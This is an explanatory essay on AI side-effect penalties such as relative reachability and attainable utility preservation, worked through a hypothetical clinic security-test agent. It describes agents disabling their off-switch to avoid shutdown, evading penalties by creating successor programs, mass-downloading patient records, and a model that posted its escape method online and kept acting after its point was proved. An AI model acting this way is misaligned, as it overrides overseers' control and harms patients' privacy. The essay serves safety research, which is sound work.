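Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI is switched on with the world in which it never was. They can't compare every detail, because any action moves atoms and eventually changes the weather. Instead, they describe the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is:

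R = the largest value, over all w, of |P(w | AI on) − P(w | AI off)|

Here w is one complete set of results for all the measurements. The penalty is small if switching on the AI barely changes the probability of any set. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of the measurements.

Using probabilities also excludes accidents that nobody could foresee. If an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter whose vote then decides an election, Armstrong and Levinstein don't want the breakfast to count as a large impact.

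Somebody still has to decide which measurements matter. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth. Over a billion years, this would shift the planets' orbits and displace so much mass that killing every human would seem trivial by comparison. At the clinic, measurements such as the number of records and the load on the server would reveal a deletion or a crash, but a silent copy of all 10,000 records might change none of them.

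### States, actions and Q-values

Later impact measures use ideas from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

- A **state** (s) is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as which records exist and who is logged in.
- An **action** (a) is something the agent can do in that state. The **no-op** (∅) is the action of doing nothing.
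- A **reward function** expresses a goal in numbers, by giving points for certain states or actions.
- A **Q-value**, Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues the goal as well as possible. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less.

A Q-value measures what the agent could achieve, whether or not it intends to. An agent that picks up the key to a locked room has a higher Q-value for getting inside, even if it never opens the door.

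### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure harm as a loss of options. In the simplest version, the reachability R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. For a current state s and a baseline state b, the penalty is:

d(s; b) = (1/N) × the sum, over all N states y, of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

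This is the average loss of reachability across all states. The "max" turns every gain into zero, so only losses count.

Suppose a system holds two records, and each is either intact or permanently deleted. All four possible states are reachable at the start. Deleting one record makes two of them unreachable, for a penalty of 2/4, or 0.5. Deleting both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave both cases the maximum penalty of 1. An agent that had already deleted one record therefore had no reason to spare the other.

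However, relative reachability counts states rather than records. If the same system held 10,000 records, deleting one would still score 0.5, deleting ten would score 0.999, and deleting all of them would score almost exactly 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value. This could correct the problem, but someone would have to supply the weights. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, so it is practical only in very small environments.

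### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, set out attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer gives the agent several auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays a penalty for any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

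scale(s) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals i, of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP score = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on arbitrary units. Otherwise, scoring every goal out of 100 instead of 10 would make the penalty ten times as large.

Suppose the clinic's agent has two auxiliary goals, finding records quickly and updating them correctly. Each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing.

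| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Penalty | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Read a marker | 9.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1/20 = 0.005 |
| Delete the database | 2 | 5 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| Take an administrator's password | 14 | 12 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6/20 = 0.3 |

Reading the marker takes a little time and gets a small penalty, while deleting the database gets a penalty 130 times as large. If proving the claim earns 1 point and λ is 1, the marker test scores 0.995 and deletion scores 0.35, so the agent would choose the marker test. But if deletion were the only way to prove the claim, the agent would still prefer it to doing nothing unless the designer set a higher λ.

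AUP counts gains as much as losses, so it penalises taking the password, which makes both goals easier. Relative reachability would not penalise the action, since the agent has lost nothing. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that introduced AUP, argues that gaining power is a kind of impact because power helps with almost any goal.

Counting gains also discourages an agent from resisting shutdown. If doing nothing means that someone will switch the agent off, staying on improves its ability to achieve every goal. A measure that counted only losses would not penalise this gain.

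### Three baselines

The same formula can encourage very different behaviour depending on the baseline.

| Baseline | What the agent's world is compared with | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent may stop other people from changing anything |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own success |
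| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent has little reason to clean up after itself |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the starting-state problem with a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt first. At the clinic, an agent that uses the starting state as its baseline might try to stop doctors from updating records during the test.

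The inaction baseline avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so the robot is penalized for every moment the vase stays intact. After collecting its reward, the robot can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

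With stepwise inaction, the robot incurs a penalty only once, when it rescues the vase. After that, the baseline is a world in which the vase is safe, so the robot gains nothing by destroying it.

This baseline misses delayed harm unless the agent also looks ahead. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. The agent therefore has to predict what would happen over several steps if it took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it did nothing from the start. Researchers call these predictions rollouts.

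Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when inaction is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the formula wouldn't penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a safer default, such as following the road, but a designer would have to define one for each kind of task.

### Experiments from 2019 and 2020

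Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. It earned 1 point for completing its task. The researchers also kept a score hidden from the agent, from which they subtracted 2 points if it caused a side effect. By default, the agent had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, a discount factor of 0.996 and a λ of 0.67.

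The full version of AUP could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. A simpler version had no model and learned only from 6,000 practice runs. The relative reachability agent could also plan ahead, but it used the inaction baseline.

| Side effect to avoid | Full AUP | AUP without a model | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
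| Bumping into a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Disabling the agent's off-switch | Passed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

In the off-switch world, the agent shut down after two steps unless it disabled the switch. A simplified case shows why AUP failed without a model. If the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because Q-values are calculated as if the agent will then pursue the goal as well as possible, which here means disabling the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though leaving the switch alone would have led to shutdown, which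 is worth 0.

The full version of AUP compared disabling the switch with doing nothing until the shutdown happened, so it found the much larger difference. It passed because it had a perfect model, which an agent working on a real website wouldn't have. Relative reachability and a version of AUP that counted only losses failed because avoiding shutdown took away none of the agent's options.

The experiments don't show that AUP is better than relative reachability in every respect. Turner and colleagues blamed the vase failure on the inaction baseline, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with stepwise inaction and a penalty for gains. In Krakovna and colleagues' own experiments, both measures passed the sushi, vase and crate tests with the stepwise baseline. For each test, though, the researchers chose the penalty weight that gave the best true performance, which a designer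 could do only if they already knew which side effects to look for.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned points for building or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells unrelated to its task. This time AUP had only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from what the agent saw while exploring at random. The researchers compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

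| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells in a simple, static world | 28% as many | Higher |
| Remove red cells from a static world | About 75% as many | About the same |
| Build cells among more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Build cells while others appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |

A cruder method that penalised any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward, and in the fourth task it usually earned none. AUP was therefore most useful where the world changed by itself. The researchers tested the agents in the same environments they had trained in. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the AUP agent stopped moving.

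These agents were far simpler than today's, which write code and use ordinary software. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language models by replacing its Q-values with scores from other models and adjusting λ automatically.

### How the measures would treat a demonstration

The formulas suggest how these measures would work at the clinic, but the following points are inferences and not experimental results.

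Relative reachability could miss the theft of private data. If an agent copies all 10,000 records, the originals are still there and the agent can delete its copy. Every state of the database is still reachable, so the penalty is zero. The penalty would be higher if the description of each state included who had seen which records, because a state in which no outsider had read them would become permanently unreachable. But the designer would have to think of including this information, just as someone listing forbidden actions would have to think of including data theft.

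AUP might penalise the copy, because having the records at hand could make some auxiliary goals easier. But the penalty would depend on how useful the data was to the agent, not on how much its exposure hurt patients. A file of psychiatric diagnoses might help the agent with none of its goals, so copying it would receive a penalty close to zero. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) argues more generally that AUP protects the agent's own options. Turner used those options as a stand-in for people's options because the latter are harder to formalise.

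This also makes AUP a poor measure of the side effects of publishing information. When the early version of Mythos Preview posted its escape method on public websites, it mainly changed what other people could do. Its own abilities probably stayed about the same, so AUP might have given the posts a low penalty.

A penalty based only on the final state of a database would miss disclosures. If an agent edits a comment in a test patient's file and then restores it, the database ends up unchanged. The same is true if the agent reads a real patient's record and then deletes its copy, but that patient has still lost some privacy. A better measure would count the disclosure when it happens and keep the penalty in place even if the agent later deletes its copy.

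AUP with stepwise inaction can discourage an agent from cleaning up. In the worked example, taking the administrator's password raised the values of the two auxiliary goals from 10 each to 14 and 12. If the agent later deletes the password, both values return to 10. Doing nothing would have left them at 14 and 12, so the agent receives a scaled penalty of 6/26, or 0.23, for giving up power it shouldn't have had. The clinic would have to make clean-up part of the task and reward it enough to outweigh this penalty.

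### Convincing the verifier is meant to have an effect

A successful demonstration should change something. Once the clinic's manager believes the report, staff will repair the website and may warn patients. Neither would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so a simple impact measure counts both against the agent.

Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes a similar problem. A system paints a car pink, and the owner would normally notice and post about it online. If the system has to keep everything except the car's colour as close as possible to how it was, it has a reason to trick the owner into not noticing. A clinic agent with the same rule might write an accurate report that is too obscure for anyone to act on.

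Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the AI's message out of the penalty. If O is the message, the formula becomes:

R = the largest value, over all w, of |P(w | AI on, O) − P(w | AI off, O)|

This method compares two worlds in which the clinic receives the same report. The comparison only makes sense if the report could arrive without the AI, so Armstrong and Levinstein add a backup system that sends random messages. The clinic would repair its website in both worlds, so the repair adds nothing to the penalty. If the agent also crashed the site or emailed patients, those effects would appear in only one world and would still count toward the penalty.

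The exemption has to be narrow. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it does not make the message itself safe. An agent could put every patient's record in its report without incurring a penalty for the effects of sending it, so the clinic would still need its rule against including real patients' information. Exempting everything that helps to convince the manager would be worse, because a mass download would also help to convince the manager and so would be exempt.

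### Objections and replies

Offsetting, in which an agent reverses the effects of its earlier actions, can be good or bad. Putting the rescued vase back on the belt is bad. But Lindner and colleagues also describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and ought to close it, because the wind may otherwise knock over a vase. They suggest that an agent should undo what was only a means to its task, such as the open door, and leave the result of the task alone. None of the baselines they reviewed makes this distinction. At the clinic, the agent would delete saved pages but leave the report and the logs.

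One proposed solution is to allow offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays completed, so that it has a reason to leave the vase intact. Lindner and colleagues object that this also gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, since shutdown would end the reward. The clinic can avoid this problem more easily because its task is small enough that the instruction can specify the clean-up.

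An agent could also offset an impact before it happens, for example by flooding the manager's inbox so that the coming report causes little reaction. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes penalising any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its goal than doing nothing would. This rule would probably penalise the flood of emails, though Turner offered it as a promising idea and hadn't proved that it closes every such loophole.

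Critics also object that impact measures favour the status quo, because a formula that penalises all change also penalises improvements. Lindner and colleagues point out that the approach assumes people have already arranged the world roughly as they want it. This is a serious problem for an AI meant to cure diseases. It matters much less for a demonstration, since the clinic wants proof of a weakness and can make the improvements itself.

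Measuring impact against the status quo can still discourage an agent from limiting the damage if a test goes wrong. Filan describes a system that has almost finished building a nuclear power plant but hasn't yet added the safety features. With stepwise inaction, adding them counts as an impact, because the plant would leak radiation if the system did nothing. Similarly, an agent that had crashed the clinic's website might be penalized for restarting it. The clinic has already covered this case by instructing the agent to stop and report.

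If the designer has to pick auxiliary goals that reflect what people care about, the task is much like listing harms, which impact measures were meant to avoid. The best reply is that in the 2019 experiments, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent a side effect. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that most goals depend on the same things, so protecting a few protects many others.

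That reply works better for broken equipment than for privacy. A crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of many goals, but a leaked diagnosis may affect only what one patient wants. The clinic could add the goal of keeping each record unread, and AUP would then penalise opening one, but only because the clinic had already identified the harm itself.

Some researchers accept that lists are necessary. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a way to price the risks of agents' actions. This method, too, compares each action with doing nothing, but it counts a change only if the agent can't easily reverse it and it affects an item named in a contract, such as a database, a message to an outsider or a security permission. A silent copy of the records would count only if the contract named their confidentiality.

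A capable agent might also get around the measure. Relative reachability and AUP both score the agent's own abilities, so Naiff and Goel warn that an agent could avoid a penalty by creating a second program, or persuading a person, to act in its place. In 2018, Turner expected AUP to penalize an agent about as much for creating a powerful successor as for becoming powerful itself. But Naiff and Goel cite later work by Armstrong showing that an independent second program can get around limits on gaining power. The agent also calculates the penalty from its own predictions, so a mistaken model of the clinic's system would produce a mistaken score.

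*Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* adds that companies under competitive pressure may not accept the extra computing and training time, and that low-impact agents may be hard to make useful. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* replies that nobody meant these penalties to be a complete solution. Arbital suggests a more modest use: ranking a plan's effects by size so that a person can check the largest before the agent acts. At the clinic, deleting the database would then appear above the marker test on the security manager's list, but copying the records might still appear near the bottom.

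## Choosing the least harmful plan that is good enough

An impact measure, or the clinic's own list of harm figures, gives a number for the damage each plan would do. The agent still needs a rule for weighing that number against the proof the plan would provide.

### Three decision rules

| Rule | What the agent chooses | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Least harm | The least harmful plan that meets the standard of proof | Which plans meet the standard, and their order from least to most harmful |
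| Harm limit | The plan with the strongest proof whose harm is within a limit | How each plan's harm compares with the limit, and the order of the plans by proof |
| Trade-off | The plan with the highest value of proof − λ × harm | Both quantities in numbers, and λ |

The formal definition of minimal sufficient action uses the least-harm rule. If harms are certain, this rule needs the least information. The clinic only has to judge that reading a marker is less harmful than reading a real record, without putting a number on the harm of a leaked record.

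The agent chooses option B, the marker test, under every rule if the standard is 0.99, the harm limit is 0.5 and λ is 1. The rules give different answers when the options are worse or the numbers are wrong.

Suppose the clinic demands a probability of 0.999, which none of the four options reaches alone. Under the least-harm rule, the agent reports that it can't prove the claim. The other two rules don't include the standard, so the agent carries out the best-scoring plan even if that plan can't meet it. With a high limit or a very small λ, the agent would download all the records and still not reach 0.999. An agent using either rule should check whether the plan's expected proof meets the standard before it acts.

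The least-harm rule has the opposite problem, since it sets no limit on harm. If the standard were 0.997, only option D would meet it, and an agent authorised to download everything would do so. The clinic can prevent this by adding a harm limit or by not authorising mass downloads.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents designed on a principle close to the least-harm rule. The user specifies a range of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The agent aims for that range instead of the best possible result, and uses any remaining freedom to act more cautiously. If the target is feasible, the algorithm guarantees that the agent will meet it, but only on average. At the clinic, an agent that chose B half the time and D half the time would reach an average probability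 of 0.997. The clinic should therefore require every test to meet the standard.

### The trade-off rule at the clinic

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient, by taking the outcome minus a "risk-aversion factor" times the rate of harm. For the clinic, the value of proof can be the probability that the claim is true given the evidence.

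| Option | Probability | Harm | Score if λ = 10 | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: software version | 0.500 | 0 | **0.500** | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B: marker | 0.996 | 0.1 | −0.004 | **0.896** | 0.996 |
| C: one real record | 0.996 | 1 | −9.004 | −0.004 | 0.996 |
| D: all the records | 0.998 | 10,000 | −99,999 | −9,999 | **0.997** |

The agent prefers the more harmful of two plans when λ is less than the extra probability divided by the extra harm. Option B has a probability 0.496 higher than option A's and does 0.1 more harm, so the agent prefers B to A when λ is below about 4.96. Option D has a probability about 0.002 higher than B's and does 9,999.9 more harm, so the agent prefers B to D when λ is above about 0.0000002. Option C has the same probability as B but does more harm, so the agent never chooses it when λ is positive.

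The top of the range for B is about 25 million times the bottom, so the clinic doesn't need a precise λ. The range is this wide partly because a probability can't exceed 1, which leaves only 0.004 to gain after option B. If the clinic valued proof by its likelihood ratio instead, option D would be worth 2,000 and option B 1,000, and the agent would download everything at any λ below 0.1.

A safer choice is to give every plan that meets the standard a value of 1 and every other plan a value of 0. Option D's extra certainty then adds no value, and B scores higher than D at any positive λ.

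The trade-off rule can also miss a good compromise. Suppose that in option E, the agent checks whether the test record exists on the website without opening it. This does 0.05 units of harm and has a likelihood ratio of 8, which brings the probability to 0.667. If the clinic needs a probability of only 0.6, E is the least harmful plan that is good enough. But A scores higher than E when λ is above 3.33, and B scores higher than E when λ is below 6.59, so the trade-off rule never chooses E, whatever the value of λ.

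*GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes that adding up weighted goals works poorly when the best available compromises form a curve that bends inwards, as it does around option E.

Under some conditions, a harm limit and a penalty lead to the same compromises. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves this for a broad class of agents that may choose their actions at random. For example, an agent that tossed a coin between A and B would do 0.05 units of harm on average and reach an average probability of 0.748, which is better than E. However, *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that solving the problem with a fixed λ often produces a plan without randomness, even when the best solution within the limit requires it. The clinic wants an answer it can rely on every time, so the coin toss can't replace option E.

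### What one wrong harm score can do

Suppose the clinic scores option D incorrectly. It might count the download as one event instead of 10,000 and give D a harm of 1. Or it might check only for changes to the database, notice a slight load on the server and give D a harm of 0.05. The table shows what the agent would choose with a standard of 0.99, a harm limit of 1 or a λ of 0.001. Ties go to the less harmful plan.

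| Harm recorded for D | Least harm | Harm limit | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (correct) | B | B | B |
| 1 | B | D | D |
| 0.05 | D | D | D |

The least-harm rule still gives the right answer despite the first mistake, because D still looks worse than B. The second mistake makes D look both safer and more convincing than B, so all the rules fail.

Comparing many plans makes such mistakes more likely to matter. Suppose the agent considers 20 sufficient plans that would each do 1 unit of harm, and its estimate of each plan's harm is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.1. The agent would choose that plan believing it was as harmless as the marker test.

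Economists call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates it with simulated refugee resettlement data, built so that no way of matching people to cities could raise employment above the level from random placement. A standard evaluation method still estimated gains of about 60%. Choosing a policy with one set of data and evaluating it with another doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the models fitted to each set can be wrong in the same direction. At the clinic, a second AI model's opinion of the chosen plan may therefore add little, and testing the plan on invented records would be a better check.

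Broad categories of harm may be easier to get right than exact figures. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply a trade-off rule to the software tools an agent can use. They assign a risk of 0 to tools that only read information, 1 to tools that make limited or reversible changes, and 4 to tools that do something irreversible or visible to outsiders. In their tests, a λ of 1.25 was enough to make the agent prefer a safe route over one with a single high-risk tool, even when the safe route was up to five steps longer.

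When it is unclear which of two categories a tool belongs in, Iyer and Babu choose the higher. This may add an unnecessary authorisation check, but it avoids exposing a dangerous tool through too low a label. The clinic would have to round up consistently. If it raised the marker test's harm to 2 because of doubts about the live system but left option C at 1, an agent following the least-harm rule would choose C and read a real patient's record.

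### How strong the penalty should be

A designer with a good impact measure still has to decide how much impact to allow. Alex Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation, discusses this choice in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (posted as TurnTrout, 2020). His example is a robot called Frank, which has to fetch the pinkest object it can find. Pinkness represents utility, meaning how well a plan scores on the stated goal, and distance represents impact. Some very pink objects represent catastrophic plans, but they are far away.

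Frank can follow either of two versions of the rule:

- **Constrained:** choose the plan with the highest utility whose impact is no more than R.
- **Scaled:** choose the plan with the highest value of utility − impact/R.

The constrained version is the harm-limit rule. The scaled version is the trade-off rule with R = 1/λ, so a larger R makes Frank bolder.

A choice between two jobs shows when the scaled version switches plans. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. Someone who values their time at $10 an hour should mow the lawn, even though the route averages $11.25 an hour, because choosing the route over mowing adds only $25 for three more hours, or $8.33 an hour. Similarly, the clinic should judge option D by the 0.002 it adds to the proof from option B, not by all the proof it provides.

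As R rises from zero in the clinic example, the constrained version switches to B at 0.1 and to D at 10,000, while the scaled version switches to B at about 0.2 and to D at about 5 million. The scaled version therefore leaves much more room for error in setting R. TurnTrout prefers it partly because it tends to choose catastrophic plans only at higher values of R, although it can skip plans such as option E.

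A commenter, Donald Hobson, objected that a plan with enormous impact could have even more enormous utility, so a fixed limit would be safer. TurnTrout replied that the analysis keeps utility between 0 and 1. With that restriction, a designer needs only four numbers to check that a good plan will appear before a catastrophe:

- the largest impact of any satisfactory plan, ignoring plans that are clearly worse than another (I_good)
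- the smallest impact of any catastrophe (I_bad)
- the lowest utility that counts as satisfactory (u_low)
- the utility of the best satisfactory plan (u_high)

They give two limits on R:

R_good = I_good / (u_high − u_low)

R_bad = (I_bad − I_good) / (1 − u_low)

The agent chooses a satisfactory plan by the time R reaches R_good, and it does not choose a catastrophic plan before R reaches R_bad. If R_bad is larger than R_good, the agent chooses a satisfactory plan first. Suppose every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any satisfactory plan, and satisfactory plans have utilities from 0.4 to 0.7. Then R_bad is at least 4.5 times R_good. If catastrophic plans had only three times the impact, R_bad could equal R_good, leaving no guaranteed safe range.

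At the clinic, I_good is 0.1 and I_bad is 10,000, while the utilities are 0.99 and 0.996. R_good is about 17 and R_bad is about 1 million. With R set to 17 (a λ of about 0.06), the agent chooses option B on its first attempt. The calculation gives a smaller safe range than the full list of options does, because it allows for plans nobody has examined. That makes it more useful when the agent can think of plans that the clinic can't.

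The guarantee still relies on the clinic knowing the smallest impact a catastrophe could have. If the clinic had recorded option D's harm as 0.05, the true I_bad would be lower than I_good, and the guarantee would no longer hold. TurnTrout acknowledges that judgements about the gap in impact will remain informal.

### Starting with a severe penalty

A designer who doesn't know the right λ can start too high and reduce it:

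1. Set λ so high that the agent chooses a plan with almost no impact.
2. Ask the agent which plan it would carry out, and check whether that plan meets the standard of proof.
3. If it doesn't, reduce λ by a fixed proportion and ask again.
4. Use the first plan that meets the standard, and don't reduce λ any further.

If the clinic starts λ at 100 and halves it each time, the agent chooses option A until λ reaches 3.125, when it switches to B. The agent would choose D only after another 24 halvings. But if the clinic had recorded D's harm as 0.05, the agent would go straight from A to D when λ reached 6.25.

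In gridworld experiments by Turner and colleagues, the agent began to cause side effects in the crate test when λ was low, and it never reached its goal when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended any chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals, so it carried the full scaled penalty of 1. The agent's reward for success was therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is greater than 1.

Armstrong and Levinstein object that the safe range might be very narrow. A designer could lower the penalty a million times while the AI did nothing, and the next reduction could take it straight to dangerous behaviour. There might be no safe range at all, if any visible action by a powerful AI would affect how the world later develops. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that they can't.

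TurnTrout's condition resolves the concern about a narrow range if the designer can show that the gap exists. Each reduction in λ must also be by a smaller factor than the gap. If R_bad is 4.5 times R_good, halving λ is safe, but dividing it by ten could skip every satisfactory plan. The starting point also matters, because an R of 1 has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the unit of impact. TurnTrout suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip. The clinic could use the impact of one request for a test record.

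Asking for the plan before the agent acts helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad one, so the condition doesn't answer the concern about effects that people can't see. The clinic's manager could easily spot a mass download, but might miss an unusual request that would crash the server.

### Adjusting λ from feedback

For agents that perform many tasks, Overman and Bayati adjust λ after each action:

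new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss is between 0 and 1 and measures how badly the action turned out. The target is the average loss the user will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With a target of 0.05 and η set to 0.3, a complete failure raises λ by 0.285, while a safe action lowers it by 0.015.

They proved that after n actions, the average loss is at most:

target + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1)/n

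Here λ_safe is a level at which the agent always chooses a designated safe action. The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the situations the agent faces. It assumes that the safe action never causes a loss, that every other action carries some penalty, and that the user sees the true loss after each action. If the user sees losses up to d actions late, the limit rises by at most d/n.

If the clinic treated option A as the safe action, λ_safe would be 4.96. Starting from zero with the same η, the agent would need about 350 actions to reduce the extra term to 0.05. If the measure gave option D a harm of only 0.0001, λ_safe would be about 4,980, and the same reduction would take more than 330,000 actions. The guarantee is of little use when the measure gives a dangerous action almost the same harm as the safe one.

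Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, an AI agent wrote three repairs with different amounts of effort. Half the time, they secretly told it to put a vulnerability in the most thorough repair. They called a weaker model ten times to score each repair, and the program used those scores to calculate the penalty. The least thorough repair served as the safe action.

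| Setting | Chosen repairs with a planted vulnerability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safe action | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to most of its targets, but making the agent safer meant it solved far fewer problems. At a target of 5%, the agent solved only slightly more problems than it would have with the safe action alone. In a text game with moral choices, however, a target of 15% reduced the rate of violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

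The method controls how often harm happens, so harm will eventually occur at whatever rate is allowed. Suppose a company runs the clinic test for many clients, counts a mass download as a loss of 1, and starts λ at 1 with a target of 5%. After 67 safe tests, λ reaches zero and the next agent downloads all the records. λ then rises, but it falls back to zero over the next 19 safe tests and another mass download follows, which makes one download in every twenty tests, the 5% the company allowed.

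This would be acceptable for small harms such as a brief slowdown, but not for exposing 10,000 patients. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The method also has to learn from failures, but the clinic wants to prevent the first one.

### Rare, severe harms

All these rules can favor a bad plan because they rely on expected harm, which can be low even when a plan has a small chance of causing a disaster. Suppose a faster way to read the marker normally does no harm but has a 1 in 200,000 chance of exposing every record. Its expected harm is 0.05, half that of option B, so an agent following the least-harm rule would choose it.

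Conditional value at risk is a more cautious measure because it averages only the worst fraction of outcomes (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2026). Over the worst 1%, the faster method has an average harm of 5, compared with 0.1 for option B, so the agent would choose B. The user still has to decide what fraction to count. Over the worst 0.0005%, the faster method's average harm would be 10,000.

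Averages can also hide differences between AI models. *SHARP* (2026) found that models with similar average scores for social harm differed widely in the worst 5% of cases.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use a related measure to control agents while they work. Before each step, their system samples possible results, scores the risk of each and gives the most weight to the worst. It compares the total with the risk budget remaining for the whole task. If the step would exceed the budget, the system looks for a different one. After several failed attempts, it gives a fixed safe response and ends the task.

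Pan and colleagues tested the system against attackers who gave agents malicious instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the attacks succeeded 48% of the time, and 78% of the time when an ordinary average replaced the worst-case measure. This supports paying more attention to bad outcomes, but attacks were common in the test, so the result is weaker evidence about accidents that almost never happen. For example, a system that sampled 1,000 results of the faster marker test would miss the mass exposure 99.5% of the time.

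The clinic probably doesn't know whether the chance is 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 2,000, the expected harm would be 5 instead of 0.05, and the faster method would be worse than reading a real record. This uncertainty is another reason to exclude such methods before applying the least-harm rule.

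## Getting the agent to stop once the point is proved

Once the clinic's agent has read the marker, it has all the proof the clinic asked for and should stop. However, even when a goal needs only a little work, an agent may do more.

### How a limited goal can lead to unlimited action

Suppose the agent's only aim is to get the clinic to accept its claim. The argument that it would carry on after reading the marker has four premises:

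1. The agent values only the probability that the clinic accepts the claim.
2. That probability never reaches 1. The manager might overlook the report, or the agent might have copied the marker wrongly.
3. The agent can always do something more that raises the probability slightly.
4. Doing more costs the agent nothing.

If all four are true, the agent carries on, and the same reasoning applies after every further action. Suppose it puts the chance of acceptance at 99% after sending the marker, and each further action removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The chance rises to 99.9%, then 99.99%. All these further actions together can't add more than one percentage point, but an agent with no reason to stop would download 10,000 records to gain a fraction of that point.

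The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips could never rule out that it had imagined making them or had false memories, so it might keep building infrastructure to reduce the remaining doubt. The early version of Mythos Preview also kept going after its email had proved the point, though that alone doesn't show that it was trying to remove any remaining doubt.

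### Setting a threshold

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent that 99% is enough. The economist Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough result "satisficing". *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes it as aiming for a range of acceptable outcomes instead of the best one.

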